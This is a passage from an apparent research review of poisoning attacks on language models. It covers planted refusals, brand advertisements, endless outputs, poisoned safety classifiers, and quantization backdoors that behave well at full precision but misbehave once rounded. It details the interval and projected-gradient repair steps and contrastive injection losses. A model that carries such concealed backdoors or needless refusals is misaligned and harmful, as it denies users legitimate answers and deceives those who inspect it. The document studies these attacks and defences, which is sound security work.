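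Evidence from other kinds of poison is mixed but generally discouraging for defenders. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a classifier trained to sort examples into clean data and four varieties of poison, each with a different target, such as Catholicism or Stalin. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This accuracy somewhat understates its value as a filter, because a poisoned example assigned to the wrong variety of poison would still be removed.

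*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines the filters that developers use to clean web text for pretraining. For three published sets of poisoned data, the share of text that the filters kept was within 6.4 percentage points of the share they kept of the matching clean text. None of the three sets was designed to cause refusals or promote a brand, and developers don't normally rely on these filters to check instruction data.

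Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that AutoPoison's poisoned data evades standard defences. That claim goes further than the original experiments, in which Shu and colleagues measured text quality but left filtering out the poisoned data to future work.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Whether clean data dilutes poison seems to depend on the clean data's topic. Yan and colleagues kept the Biden poison at 0.5% of the dataset and added unbiased answers about Biden. As these unbiased answers grew from 0% to 1% of the dataset, the share of the model's answers that were negative fell from 44.5% to 13%. Adding clean Python examples in the same way cut the rate of inserted code from 29.3% to 1.2%.

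An advertiser who wants the model to mention McDonald's in every answer has to counteract the effect of all the clean answers in the dataset. If the advertiser wants the mention only in answers about dinner parties, there are only a few clean answers to counteract.

Clean data on the wrong topic can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the user name Michael, and each answer was a 19th-century name no longer in use. When Michael asked other questions, the resulting model wrote like someone from the 19th century in only 8.1% of its answers. After the researchers added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

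They attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of naming a bird always occur together, so the model can't learn from them which one should trigger old-fashioned language. If it learns to associate the style mostly with the task, the style will not appear when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples show the same task without the style, so the name is left to account for it.

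When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger name from the poisoned examples in a related experiment, the effect disappeared, so their finding gives no reason to expect that clean data would strengthen an untriggered advertisement. The finding may help explain why Al Mamun and colleagues' attack benefits from helpful answers about women alongside refusals about men. It also means that the poison ratio can be a poor guide to the strength of a topical attack, which depends heavily on which clean examples are mixed with the poisoned ones.

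For attacks with a trigger, several results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service and again found that the amount of clean data made little difference. An attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and 100 poisoned documents were too few in their pretraining experiments. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reproduce private training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim copying stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the fine-tuning data grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000.

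These studies measured gibberish, changes of language, compliance with harmful requests and copied data. The assumption that a fixed number of examples is always enough is largely untested for refusals and advertisements.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The evidence on model size is even less consistent. Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that poison meant to produce random or repetitive output affected the version with 11 billion weights less than the two smaller ones.

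Yan and colleagues found a similar split. When they trained adapters for models with 7 to 65 billion weights, negative answers about Biden rose from 33% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest. The inserted line of code, however, appeared less often in the output of the 13-billion-weight model than in that of the 7-billion-weight model. They suggest that larger models are better at ignoring irrelevant material in their training data. If so, a larger model might ignore a clumsy advertisement but still learn a well-written one, which would fit the results for OPT.

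*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies something closer to brand promotion, but at an earlier stage of training. It tests whether comments planted in public discussions can make a model prefer one entity over another. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean instruction tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points, or 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect remained, although even these models are tiny by current standards.

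*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that attack success rose with model size among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Success also rose with the share of poisoned data, from zero when the data was clean to over 80% when 2% was poisoned. At most, one can conclude that size alone does not protect a model, and that whether larger models are easier or harder to poison depends on the behaviour the attacker wants.

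### Endless answers and overcautious filters

Attackers can also make a model unusable without teaching it to refuse. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long, repetitive answer. When asked to repeat a word a certain number of times, the model kept generating text until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. A version fine-tuned on ten clean examples stopped after 489 tokens on average. GPT-4 rated the two versions' answers to ordinary questions equally highly.

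The single poisoned example made up 10% of a dataset that the attacker controlled completely, so the experiment does not show what one such example would do among 52,000. The damage was also limited to requests for repetition. Poisoned examples based on long articles or computer programs did not produce endless output, even when the test used the same instructions as the training data.

An attacker can also deny people answers by poisoning a safety classifier, a separate model that many services use to screen requests. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the user gets no answer, even if the assistant would have answered it. Developers regularly update these classifiers with examples of new attacks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker who gets harmless text labelled as unsafe into such an update can make the classifier block similar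 text later.

One experiment poisoned the data used to update Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters. At most 1% of the 6,000 training examples were poisoned. When the attack targeted a particular format, such as multiple choice, the classifier flagged up to 100% of harmless questions in that format, compared with almost none after a clean update. When the attack targeted harmless requests in general, the classifier flagged up to 88% of them.

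The attack could also single out a company. After poisoning aimed at ChatGPT, the classifier flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned it, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Huang and colleagues point out that such a narrow attack is harder for the provider to notice. Attacks aimed at a subject were less reliable. The classifier wrongly flagged 98% of questions about professional law but only 47% of those about high school biology.

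To the person asking, the effect is much like that of an over-refusal attack. This is only indirect evidence about poisoned instruction data, because a classifier has to learn a single yes-or-no decision, while an assistant has to learn to write a plausible refusal.

### What researchers have measured in current models

Few of these experiments measured refusals or injected content, and those that did used models that are now old.

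| Study | Newest model attacked | Refusals or injected content measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Both, on all topics, but refusals only in OPT models |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Injected code, only in Alpaca models; otherwise sentiment |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals on chosen topics |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Neither; length of answers |
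| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Neither; mainly harmful compliance, gibberish and language switching |
| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Neither; language, persona and misalignment |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | Neither; false alarms by a classifier |

None of these models dates from 2026. The best evidence from a fairly recent assistant is the 72% refusal rate in Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, but that attack targeted only chosen topics and used unusually long training. The newest model tested with poison that acts on ordinary requests of every kind is Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and that experiment measured only how often the model mentioned a brand.

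## Experiments in which the attacker publishes a model for others to quantize

In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker who publishes a model can make it start refusing requests or advertising only once a user quantizes it. They adapted an attack that other researchers had built for image classifiers.

### The earlier attack on image classifiers

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to assign any picture with a small white square in its corner to a class the attacker chose, such as "airplane". They then trained the full-precision model to ignore the square, while keeping every weight within half a rounding step of its earlier value so that it would still round to the same 8-bit integer.

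They tested three network designs on three sets of images. At full precision, the finished models put 0.2% to 1.0% of the marked pictures in the attacker's class, about what ordinary mistakes would produce. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and other small devices, the rate was 98.8% to 100%.

Ma and colleagues first tried to train for good behaviour at full precision and bad behaviour after rounding at the same time, but this did not work reliably. With two steps, the first produces a model that misbehaves after rounding, so the second only has to train for good behaviour at full precision without changing the rounded model.

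These classifiers misbehaved only if someone quantized them and then showed them a white square, whereas quantizing is enough for the attacked language models.

### The three stages

In the injection step, Egashira and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on the 5,200 poisoned examples from the AutoPoison dataset, either the refusals or the McDonald's answers. For refusals, they train on the poisoned examples alone (a poison ratio of 100%). The resulting model misbehaves both at full precision and when quantized.

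Next, they compute how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Let *s* be the largest absolute value in the weight's block, and let *a*ᵢ be the allowed value to which the weight currently rounds, with *a*ᵢ₋₁ and *a*ᵢ₊₁ as its neighbours. The weight *w* keeps its rounded value as long as

*s*(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 < *w* < *s*(*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2.

Each end of the interval is the midpoint between two neighbouring allowed values, multiplied by *s*. The lowest and highest allowed values have a neighbour on only one side, so on the other side the interval ends at the allowed value multiplied by *s*.

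In the earlier example, the block contained the weights 0.8, 0.31 and -0.07, and the allowed values were -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The weight 0.31 rounds to 0.5, so its interval runs from 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

| Weight after the injection step | Value after quantization | Where the weight can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Nowhere |
| 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| -0.07 | 0 | -0.20 to 0.20 |

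The largest weight has to stay fixed because the quantizer multiplies every allowed value in the block by it. If that weight grew from 0.8 to 1.0, the weight 0.31 would be quantized to 0.5 instead of 0.4, even though 0.31 itself had not changed.

In the last stage, the repair step, the attacker trains the model on good answers to the instructions. After each update, the attacker moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge, a technique called projected gradient descent. For example, if an update would lower the weight 0.31 to 0.15, the procedure sets it to 0.20, the lower edge of its interval.

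Anyone who quantizes the repaired model with the same quantizer gets exactly the model that the attacker would have got by quantizing right after the injection step. *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends the attack to models that act as agents, calls a set of full-precision models with the same quantized version a quantization-equivalence class. The attacker looks for a well-behaved model in a class whose quantized version is malicious. Such a model may not exist, because the intervals could be too narrow, so this has to be tested.

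Such small movements can remove a behaviour because a model has billions of weights. Training can move nearly all of them in whichever direction helps, and rounding then undoes all those movements at once. In a clean model, rounding errors have no particular direction and mostly cancel out.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, found evidence for this explanation. They measured how quantization changed a model's loss on the attacker's preferred answers, where a lower loss means the model assigns those answers a higher probability. Quantization lowered the loss consistently across prompts in attacked models, while in clean models the changes were small and had no consistent direction.

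The intervals are essential to the attack. Egashira and colleagues ran the repair step with and without them on StarCoder-1b, a code-writing model they had trained to produce security flaws. With the intervals, the share of secure code was at least 53.2 percentage points higher at full precision than in any quantized version. Without them, the gap disappeared, because the repair had removed the behaviour from the quantized models too.

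They also simplified Ma and colleagues' method by dropping an extra penalty on changes to the rounded weights. The penalty would have widened the gap by 3.7 points but lengthened the repair step from 1 hour 24 minutes to more than 41 hours. They also changed the repair step to freeze any weights that the quantizers leave unrounded, because those weights pass into the quantized model as they are and changing them would change its behaviour too.

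The attack takes little time on data-centre hardware. For a model with 3 billion weights, each of the two training stages took around 10 minutes for refusals and 30 minutes for advertisements. Computing the intervals took less than a minute for LLM.int8() and about half an hour for NF4 and FP4.

### Covering several quantizers at once

To make the attack work for several quantizers, Egashira and colleagues compute each weight's interval under every quantizer and keep the weight inside the overlap. Suppose a second quantizer has allowed values at steps of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The weight 0.31 still rounds to 0.4, but its interval under the second quantizer is only 0.30 to 0.50. If the weight stays in that range, it rounds to 0.4 under both quantizers. The overlap is never empty, because every interval contains the weight's value after the injection step.

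The quantizer with the most allowed values usually limits how far a weight can move without rounding to a different value. LLM.int8() has 255 allowed values, so if the largest weight in the block is 0.8, the weight 0.31 can move only between about 0.3055 and 0.3118. With sixteen allowed values, as in a 4-bit format, the average interval would be about 17 times as wide.

Covering more quantizers only makes the behaviour harder to remove at full precision. It doesn't weaken the behaviour in any of the quantized models, because the injection step has already determined how strong it is there.

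### How often the quantized models misbehaved

Egashira and colleagues tested refusals on Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, small open models from Microsoft and Google. They tested content injection on both of these and on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model that had already been through safety training. Each published model had to work with all three quantizers. The table gives the percentage of 1,500 answers that showed the target behaviour. The "clean" column gives results for versions of Phi-2 and Gemma-2b tuned only on the good answers from the repair step, and for the original Phi-3-mini.

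| Model and attack | Clean, full precision | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, refusals | 2.30% | 0.67% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2b, refusals | 1.20% | 0.73% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2, McDonald's | 0.07% | 0.13% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-2b, McDonald's | 0.07% | 0.13% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, McDonald's | 0.07% | 0.27% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |

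At full precision, the attacked models look normal. Phi-2 gave about 10 refusals in 1,500 answers after the attack, rather than the roughly 35 it gave after clean tuning, so someone comparing the two versions might well prefer the attacked one.

Quantization alone explains little of the increase. The highest refusal rate recorded for a quantized clean model was 5.0%, for the clean-tuned Gemma-2b in FP4. The attacked version had a refusal rate of 39.1% in the same format, so the attack accounts for about 34 percentage points. Quantized clean versions of Phi-2 and Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.07% of answers.

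Advertisements were easier to plant than refusals in both models that received both attacks. The quantized model that refused most often still answered about six in ten questions without an informative refusal, so a user would probably see it as unreliable rather than completely broken. The researchers conclude that quantization exposes models to a much stronger attack than data poisoning does, although their injection step for refusals used only poisoned examples.

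No quantizer was consistently the most dangerous. FP4 produced the most refusals in Gemma-2b but the fewest mentions of McDonald's in Phi-3-mini. Two people who download the same model can therefore see quite different behavior depending on the quantizer they choose, which most users would expect to affect only memory and speed.

Safety training did not prevent the attack on Phi-3-mini. This is not very surprising, since safety training mainly teaches a model to handle harmful requests, and a suggestion to eat at McDonald's is not obviously harmful. The researchers did not test refusals on this model, but safety training could conceivably make them easier to plant, because the model has already learned to refuse.

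### The cost in ability

Egashira and colleagues write that their refusal attack had no consistent or significant negative effect on the models' usefulness. This is fair for some of the models they attacked but rather generous for Gemma-2b.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, clean-tuned | MMLU, refusal attack | MMLU, McDonald's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| Gemma-2b | 41.8 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
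| Phi-3-mini | 70.7 | not reported | not tested | 70.6 |

All of these scores are for full-precision models. Gemma-2b's score fell by nearly 6 points, but clean tuning on the same data lowered it by about 3, so the attack probably accounts for the other 2.5 to 3. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of this size is too large to be sampling error, though repeating the training run might give a somewhat different figure.

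A careful user could notice that this version of Gemma-2b scores lower than the original. That would be weak grounds for suspicion, because benign fine-tuning also lowers the score. The lower score might still reduce downloads.

TruthfulQA scores can mislead in the other direction. The attacked versions of Phi-2 scored 49.3 and 53.0 at full precision, compared with 41.4 for the original. Tuning on clean data also raised the score, to 51.6, so the improvement comes from instruction tuning itself. An attacker could still truthfully advertise the improvement.

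Quantized models lose some ability even without an attack, which makes any further loss from an attack harder to recognize. The clean-tuned Gemma-2b scored 34.8 on MMLU in FP4, and the attacked versions scored 35.9 and 34.7. The loss was easier to see with LLM.int8(), where the clean-tuned model scored 38.6 and the attacked versions scored 34.6 and 34.7.

Song and colleagues later repeated the attack on newer models, with equally mixed results. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 65.5 on MMLU before the refusal attack and 65.4 after it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fell from 48.2 to 43.1 under the advertising attack. The loss in benchmark performance seems to depend on the model and the target behaviour, and for some combinations it is close to zero.

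### What other researchers found with the same attack

Three other groups have since run the 2024 attack, mostly as a baseline for new attacks or defences. Song and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. Yang and colleagues used Gemma-2B again. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) used Gemma-2-2B-it and three of the models Song and colleagues had used, and asked each model 150 questions from Dolly.

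| Study | Models | Refusals when quantized | McDonald's mentions when quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Phi-2, Gemma-2b, Phi-3-mini (mentions only) | 23.4% to 39.1% | 35.7% to 74.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models | 18.0% to 40.7% | 18.9% to 35.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 25.9% to 60.7% | 80.4% to 92.9% |
| Seo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 models | 10.9% to 21.1% | 16.0% to 37.8% |

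Seo and colleagues average their figures over the three quantizers, which hides some of the variation. At full precision, the attacked models in both their experiments and Song and colleagues' refused less than 3% of requests and mentioned McDonald's in less than 1% of answers. The attack therefore works outside the laboratory that invented it.

Its strength is much less certain. For Gemma-2B in FP4, Yang and colleagues report a refusal rate of 60.7%, compared with 39.1% in the original paper. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Song and colleagues report an average McDonald's mention rate of 22.5%, while Seo and colleagues report 33.1%. Judge models can't explain the second difference, because counting mentions of a brand name doesn't require one.

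Some of this variation is noise. Song and colleagues also reproduced an attack by Dong and colleagues (2025). Their version uses the same injection step and changes only the repair step, so the two attacks should produce the same quantized models if the repair keeps the weights within the intervals. For the refusal attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the MMLU scores fit this, differing by about a tenth of a point or less, but the refusal rates in NF4 were 25.33% and 17.33%.

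The original attack also leaves room for improvement. Its injection step for refusals only makes the bad answers more likely. Song and colleagues also make the good answer to the same question less likely, by adding the term

max(0, *αL*_bad − *βL*_good + *m*),

where *L*_bad and *L*_good are the model's losses on the two answers, *α* and *β* are weights of 0.9, and the margin *m* is 20. The term keeps pushing the two answers apart until the model finds the bad one more likely by a very wide margin. The repair step uses the same idea in reverse.

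With this change, refusal rates in their quantized models rose to between 62.7% and 86.0%, and McDonald's mentions to between 65.2% and 92.4%. The gain comes from the injection step. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing the new term from that step cut the mention rate from around 80% to between 27% and 45%. Changing the loss in the repair step made little difference, as expected, because a repair that stays inside the intervals cannot affect the quantized model.

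Seo and colleagues reran the improved attack and confirmed that it was stronger overall, but their refusal rates were quite different from those of Song and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 33.6% of requests on average, about half the rate Song and colleagues had found. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 95.1%, well above the earlier 62.7% to 72.7%. The two groups used different judges, but a stricter or more lenient judge would probably have moved both figures in the same direction.

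All the models in the table are small, with fewer than 4 billion weights, and none came out after 2024. Egashira and colleagues did not try models with around 70 billion weights because they lacked the computing power. The method does not obviously depend on size, and a larger model gives the attacker more weights to adjust, so it would be unwise to assume larger models are safe.

### Why large weights help the attacker

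The width of an interval is proportional to *s*, the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight in the example were 1.6 instead of 0.8, every interval would be twice as wide. A few large weights can therefore give the attacker more freedom to change the others. They also make rounding coarser, so a model with such weights tends to lose more precision when a user quantizes it.

Egashira and colleagues compared two models that they had trained to write insecure code once quantized. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, and its intervals were almost twice as wide. Quantization lowered the share of secure code by up to 80.1 percentage points in Phi-2 and 56.3 in StarCoder-1b. The researchers conclude that models with some unusually large weights are easier to attack, and suggest that developers could reduce the risk by keeping weights small during training.

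The reasoning is sound, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The two models differ in many other ways, including size and training data. StarCoder-3b reached a gap of 79.8 points, almost the same as Phi-2's, and the paper does not report that model's weight distribution. Wider intervals also cannot account for the whole difference, because they help only with the repair. About 18 of the 24 points separating Phi-2 from StarCoder-1b come from Phi-2's more secure code at full precision, which the repair affects. The other 6 come from its less secure code after quantization, which was determined before the repair began.

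A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the intervals, which the researchers did by targeting one quantizer at a time instead of all three. The figures below are the percentage of secure code at full precision after the repair step, so higher numbers mean the attack is better hidden.

| Quantizers targeted | StarCoder-1b | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 79.8% | 98.0% |
| LLM.int8() only | 84.0% | 98.6% |
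| FP4 only | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| NF4 only | 94.5% | 98.5% |

For StarCoder-1b, the wider intervals of the 4-bit formats made the repair much more effective. For Phi-2 they made no real difference, probably because even the overlap of all three intervals was wide enough for the repair to work. Wider intervals seem to help the attacker only up to a point.

Widening the intervals may soon stop helping to hide refusals and advertisements. The repair step already brought both below 1% in every model that Egashira and colleagues attacked, including when they targeted all three quantizers, so wider intervals could hardly have hidden the behaviour better. They might still let an attacker inject a stronger behaviour and remove it with less damage to the model's abilities, but the paper includes no test of this.

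Yang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get around their defence by deliberately creating large weights. They trained Gemma-2B so that each row of certain weight matrices contained a weight near 10, and also loosened the intervals. Mentions of McDonald's in the quantized model fell slightly, from 92.9% to 89.7%, and its MMLU score fell from 39.3 to 36.7.

This does not contradict the link between large weights and vulnerability. The published results of the test cover only the quantized model, but wider intervals should mainly help at full precision. It is also unclear how large the weights became. Under LLM.int8(), a weight of 10 would make every weight in its row smaller than about 0.04 round to zero. That would probably have made the model unusable, so the added weights may have ended up well below the target.

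An attacker can also exploit the rounding of weights to zero. Seo and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhan and colleagues that inserts very large weights to cause this rounding. Adding a weight of 8 to the three-weight block, for example, would make all the other weights 0 after quantization, because even 0.8 is only a tenth of the new maximum. The attacker controls which parts of the model are erased by choosing where to put the large weights. In the eight configurations where the attack worked at all, Seo and colleagues found an average success rate of 0% before quantization and 68% after it. Adding random noise, which often disables attacks of the 2024 kind, lowered the rate only to 59%.

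A search for unusually large weights might catch that method but would probably miss the others. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), which describes another early attack on image classifiers, compared the weights of clean and attacked models and found almost the same distribution in both, with no added outliers. In the 2024 attack, the repair step leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged. Large weights may indicate that a model would be easy to attack, but they are of little use for determining whether someone has attacked it.

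## Does quantization strengthen the attack or hide it?

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues report refusal rates of up to 39.1%. They compare these with the rates of Shu and colleagues, who planted refusals through training data alone, and conclude that quantization can expose "a much stronger attack vector than instruction data poisoning". Egashira and colleagues' rates may well be higher, but the two experiments differed in many ways besides quantization. The design of the quantization attack also gives good reason to think that quantization mainly hides the behaviour.

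### The comparison with data poisoning

The claim that quantization strengthens the attack is most convincing if "stronger" means more useful to an attacker. Few people would keep using a model that openly refused a quarter of their requests, so an attacker has to keep the behaviour rare or subtle unless it can be hidden until the model is quantized. The published model refuses less than 1% of requests, so it passes inspection and can reach many people through a site like Hugging Face.

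The quantization attack doesn't necessarily reach more people than data poisoning does, though. It affects only people who choose the attacker's model and then quantize it with a method the attacker planned for. Poisoned data that got into a leading developer's training set could affect everyone who used the resulting model.

If "stronger" means that the model misbehaves more often, the comparison shows much less:

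| | Shu and colleagues | *Exploiting LLM Quantization* |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | A developer unaware of the poison | The attacker |
| Poisoned refusals | 520 to 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Clean examples alongside them | 46,800 to 51,480 | None |
| Models | OPT, 350 million to 6.7 billion weights | Phi-2 and Gemma-2b |
| Judge | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
| Answers sent to the judge | Only those containing "as an AI" | All |

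The clean examples are probably the most important difference. At a poison ratio of 10%, Shu and colleagues' models were trained on as many poisoned refusals as Phi-2 and Gemma-2b were, but also on 46,800 helpful answers, which taught them not to refuse. The injection step in the quantization attack leaves those answers out. We expect this omission to raise the refusal rate whether or not the model is quantized.

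The quantized versions of Phi-2 and Gemma-2b still answered most questions, which is perhaps surprising because the models were trained only on examples meant to be refusals. Some of those examples weren't actually refusals, and the training may have been too short to change the models completely. Rounding could also have weakened the behaviour.

### The missing measurement

Distinguishing these possibilities requires the refusal rate of the full-precision model before the repair step. Egashira and colleagues don't report it in the paper or its appendices. They give figures for clean models and for attacked models after the repair step. Their code is public, so other researchers could measure the missing rate by stopping after the injection step.

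The figure matters because the published model and the openly malicious one have the same quantized version. Let *I* be the model after injection, *P* the published model, *Q* quantization and *R* the refusal rate. Since *Q*(*P*) = *Q*(*I*), the gap that a user sees has two parts:

*R*(*Q*(*P*)) − *R*(*P*) = [*R*(*Q*(*I*)) − *R*(*I*)] + [*R*(*I*) − *R*(*P*)].

The first bracket is how much rounding changes the planted behaviour, and the second is how much of that behaviour the repair step hid. For Gemma-2b in FP4, the two add up to 38.4 percentage points. If the model refused 39% of requests before the repair, rounding added nothing. If it refused 20%, rounding nearly doubled the rate.

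The 8-bit results can roughly substitute for the missing figure. LLM.int8() rounds so finely that it barely changed the clean-tuned Gemma-2b's MMLU score, while the two 4-bit formats lowered it by about 4 points. An attacked model's behaviour in LLM.int8() should therefore be fairly close to its behaviour before the repair. If rounding strengthened the attack, the model should misbehave more in the much coarser 4-bit formats than in LLM.int8().

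The comparison is fair because the 8-bit and 4-bit versions come from the same published model. The table below gives the average change from LLM.int8() to FP4 and NF4, calculated from the published rates and rounded to whole percentage points. It includes Song and colleagues' experiments with the 2024 attack and with their own attack.

| Experiment | Change in refusals | Change in McDonald's mentions |
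|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | +5 | −10 |
| Song and colleagues, same attack | +2 | +4 |
| Song and colleagues, their own attack | +1 | 0 |

Some models changed much more than these averages suggest, in both directions. Gemma-2b refused 13 points more often in FP4 than in LLM.int8(), while Phi-3-mini mentioned McDonald's 26 points less often. Rounding can evidently change the strength of a planted behaviour, but it doesn't consistently increase it. The comparison would miss any strengthening that had already happened at 8 bits, though this is probably small because the rounding errors are so small.

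Quantization reliably brings the bad behaviour back only when it undoes the attacker's repair. If quantization generally brought out bad behaviour, a published model should misbehave under almost any quantizer. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of attacks under quantizers other than the ones they targeted. When the target was an 8-bit format and the user chose NF4, much of the attack survived in the translation model NLLB (transfer score 0.552), but almost none survived in M2M100, another translation model (0.063). In the general language models, the attack almost disappeared under NF4 and a 4-bit integer format.

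The same poisoned data also produces similar refusal rates with quite different quantizers. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues used it to attack Llama-3.1-8B through GGUF formats, and the quantized models refused 21.7% to 29.3% of requests when the attack targeted a single format. These rates are close to most of the 2024 results for Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the models also differ, but it would be expected if the injection step largely determined the attack's strength.

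### A stronger attack with the same quantizers

Song and colleagues' experiments test more directly whether the attack's strength comes from the injection step. If it does, a better injection step should raise the refusal rate even when the model, quantizers, questions and judge stay the same.

Song and colleagues compared their attack with both the 2024 attack and Q-Misalign, which Dong, Li and Guo (2025) introduced in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*. Q-Misalign was designed instead to make a quantized model comply with harmful requests, and to preserve this weakness even if a user fine-tunes the model further. Dong and colleagues had not released their code, so Song and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's description and also applied it to refusals and advertisements. The Q-Misalign results here therefore do not come from the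 original software.

The table gives the range across LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At 32-bit precision, every attacked version refused or mentioned McDonald's in less than 1% of its answers.

| Attack | Refusals when quantized | McDonald's mentions when quantized |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 18.0% to 25.3% | 22.9% to 24.9% |
| Q-Misalign, as adapted | 17.3% to 24.7% | 20.2% to 24.6% |
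| Song and colleagues | 62.7% to 72.7% | 69.4% to 75.7% |

The quantizers were the same, so quantization can't explain the gain of around 45 points. The gain is also too large to be sampling error.

Because the 2024 attack and Q-Misalign share an injection step, their quantized versions should behave alike, and they mostly do. Across four models and three quantizers, their rates of McDonald's mentions differ by 4 percentage points or less in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in NF4, where the rate is 32.7% for the 2024 attack and 22.0% for Q-Misalign. Those rates also seem to come from 150 answers each, so one difference of this size among twelve could easily be chance.

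Song and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the injection step to push the good and bad answers apart. With their settings, it stops only when the model's average loss on the good answer exceeds its average loss on the bad one by about 22. At that point, a typical token in the bad answer is more than four billion times as probable as a typical token in the good one, so the contrastive loss will probably stay active for most of the training.

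To find out which change mattered, they trained nine versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to advertise McDonald's, using the ordinary loss (in squared form), the contrastive loss or both in each step. These are the average rates of McDonald's mentions across the three quantizers:

| Loss in the injection step | Repair with contrastive loss | Repair with ordinary loss | Repair with both |
|---|---|---|---|
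| Contrastive only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary only | 33.3% | 30.7% | 36.9% |
| Both | 78.9% | 78.4% | 81.6% |

The injection step affects the rate much more than the repair step does, as the argument from the intervals implies. Adding the contrastive loss to the ordinary loss in the injection step raises the rate by at least 44 points, while changing the repair step moves it by about 6 points at most, which could be noise.

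The contrastive loss fails on its own because a model can satisfy it without learning to advertise, by making the good answer extremely improbable even if the bad answer remains improbable too. The ordinary loss is needed to teach the model what to write instead.

The ablation covers only advertisements, one small model and apparently one training run per version. But Seo and colleagues found an even larger effect on refusals when they tested both attacks on Gemma-2-2B-it. The 2024 attack made the model refuse in 10.9% of answers on average, while Song and colleagues' attack made it refuse in every answer. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 37.8% to 99.3%.

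Another of their results suggests that such a strong attack can overshoot. With the attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused in 54.7% of answers under LLM.int8() and 62.7% under NF4, but only 1.3% under FP4. When they used a standard method to partly correct the FP4 version's rounding errors, refusals jumped to 81.3%. The correction moves the model towards its full-precision version, which never refused, so one would expect fewer refusals. Perhaps the uncorrected model's answers were too garbled for the judge to recognize as refusals. Seo and colleagues don't investigate this, but coarser rounding seems to have suppressed the attack here.

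Concealment still matters to the attacker, because a model that refused 70% of requests at full precision would be useless for luring users. The repair step can hide even this much misbehaviour, so the attacker can make the injection step as aggressive as they like. Song and colleagues call quantization a "robust and practical trigger", which describes its role better than saying that it strengthens the attack.

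### Does ordinary poison survive quantization?

Most poisoned models would come from attackers who had not planned for quantization. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data and a user later quantizes the model, there is no repair step for rounding to undo, and the rounding errors have no particular connection to the poison. They might weaken the behaviour, leave it unchanged or occasionally strengthen it.

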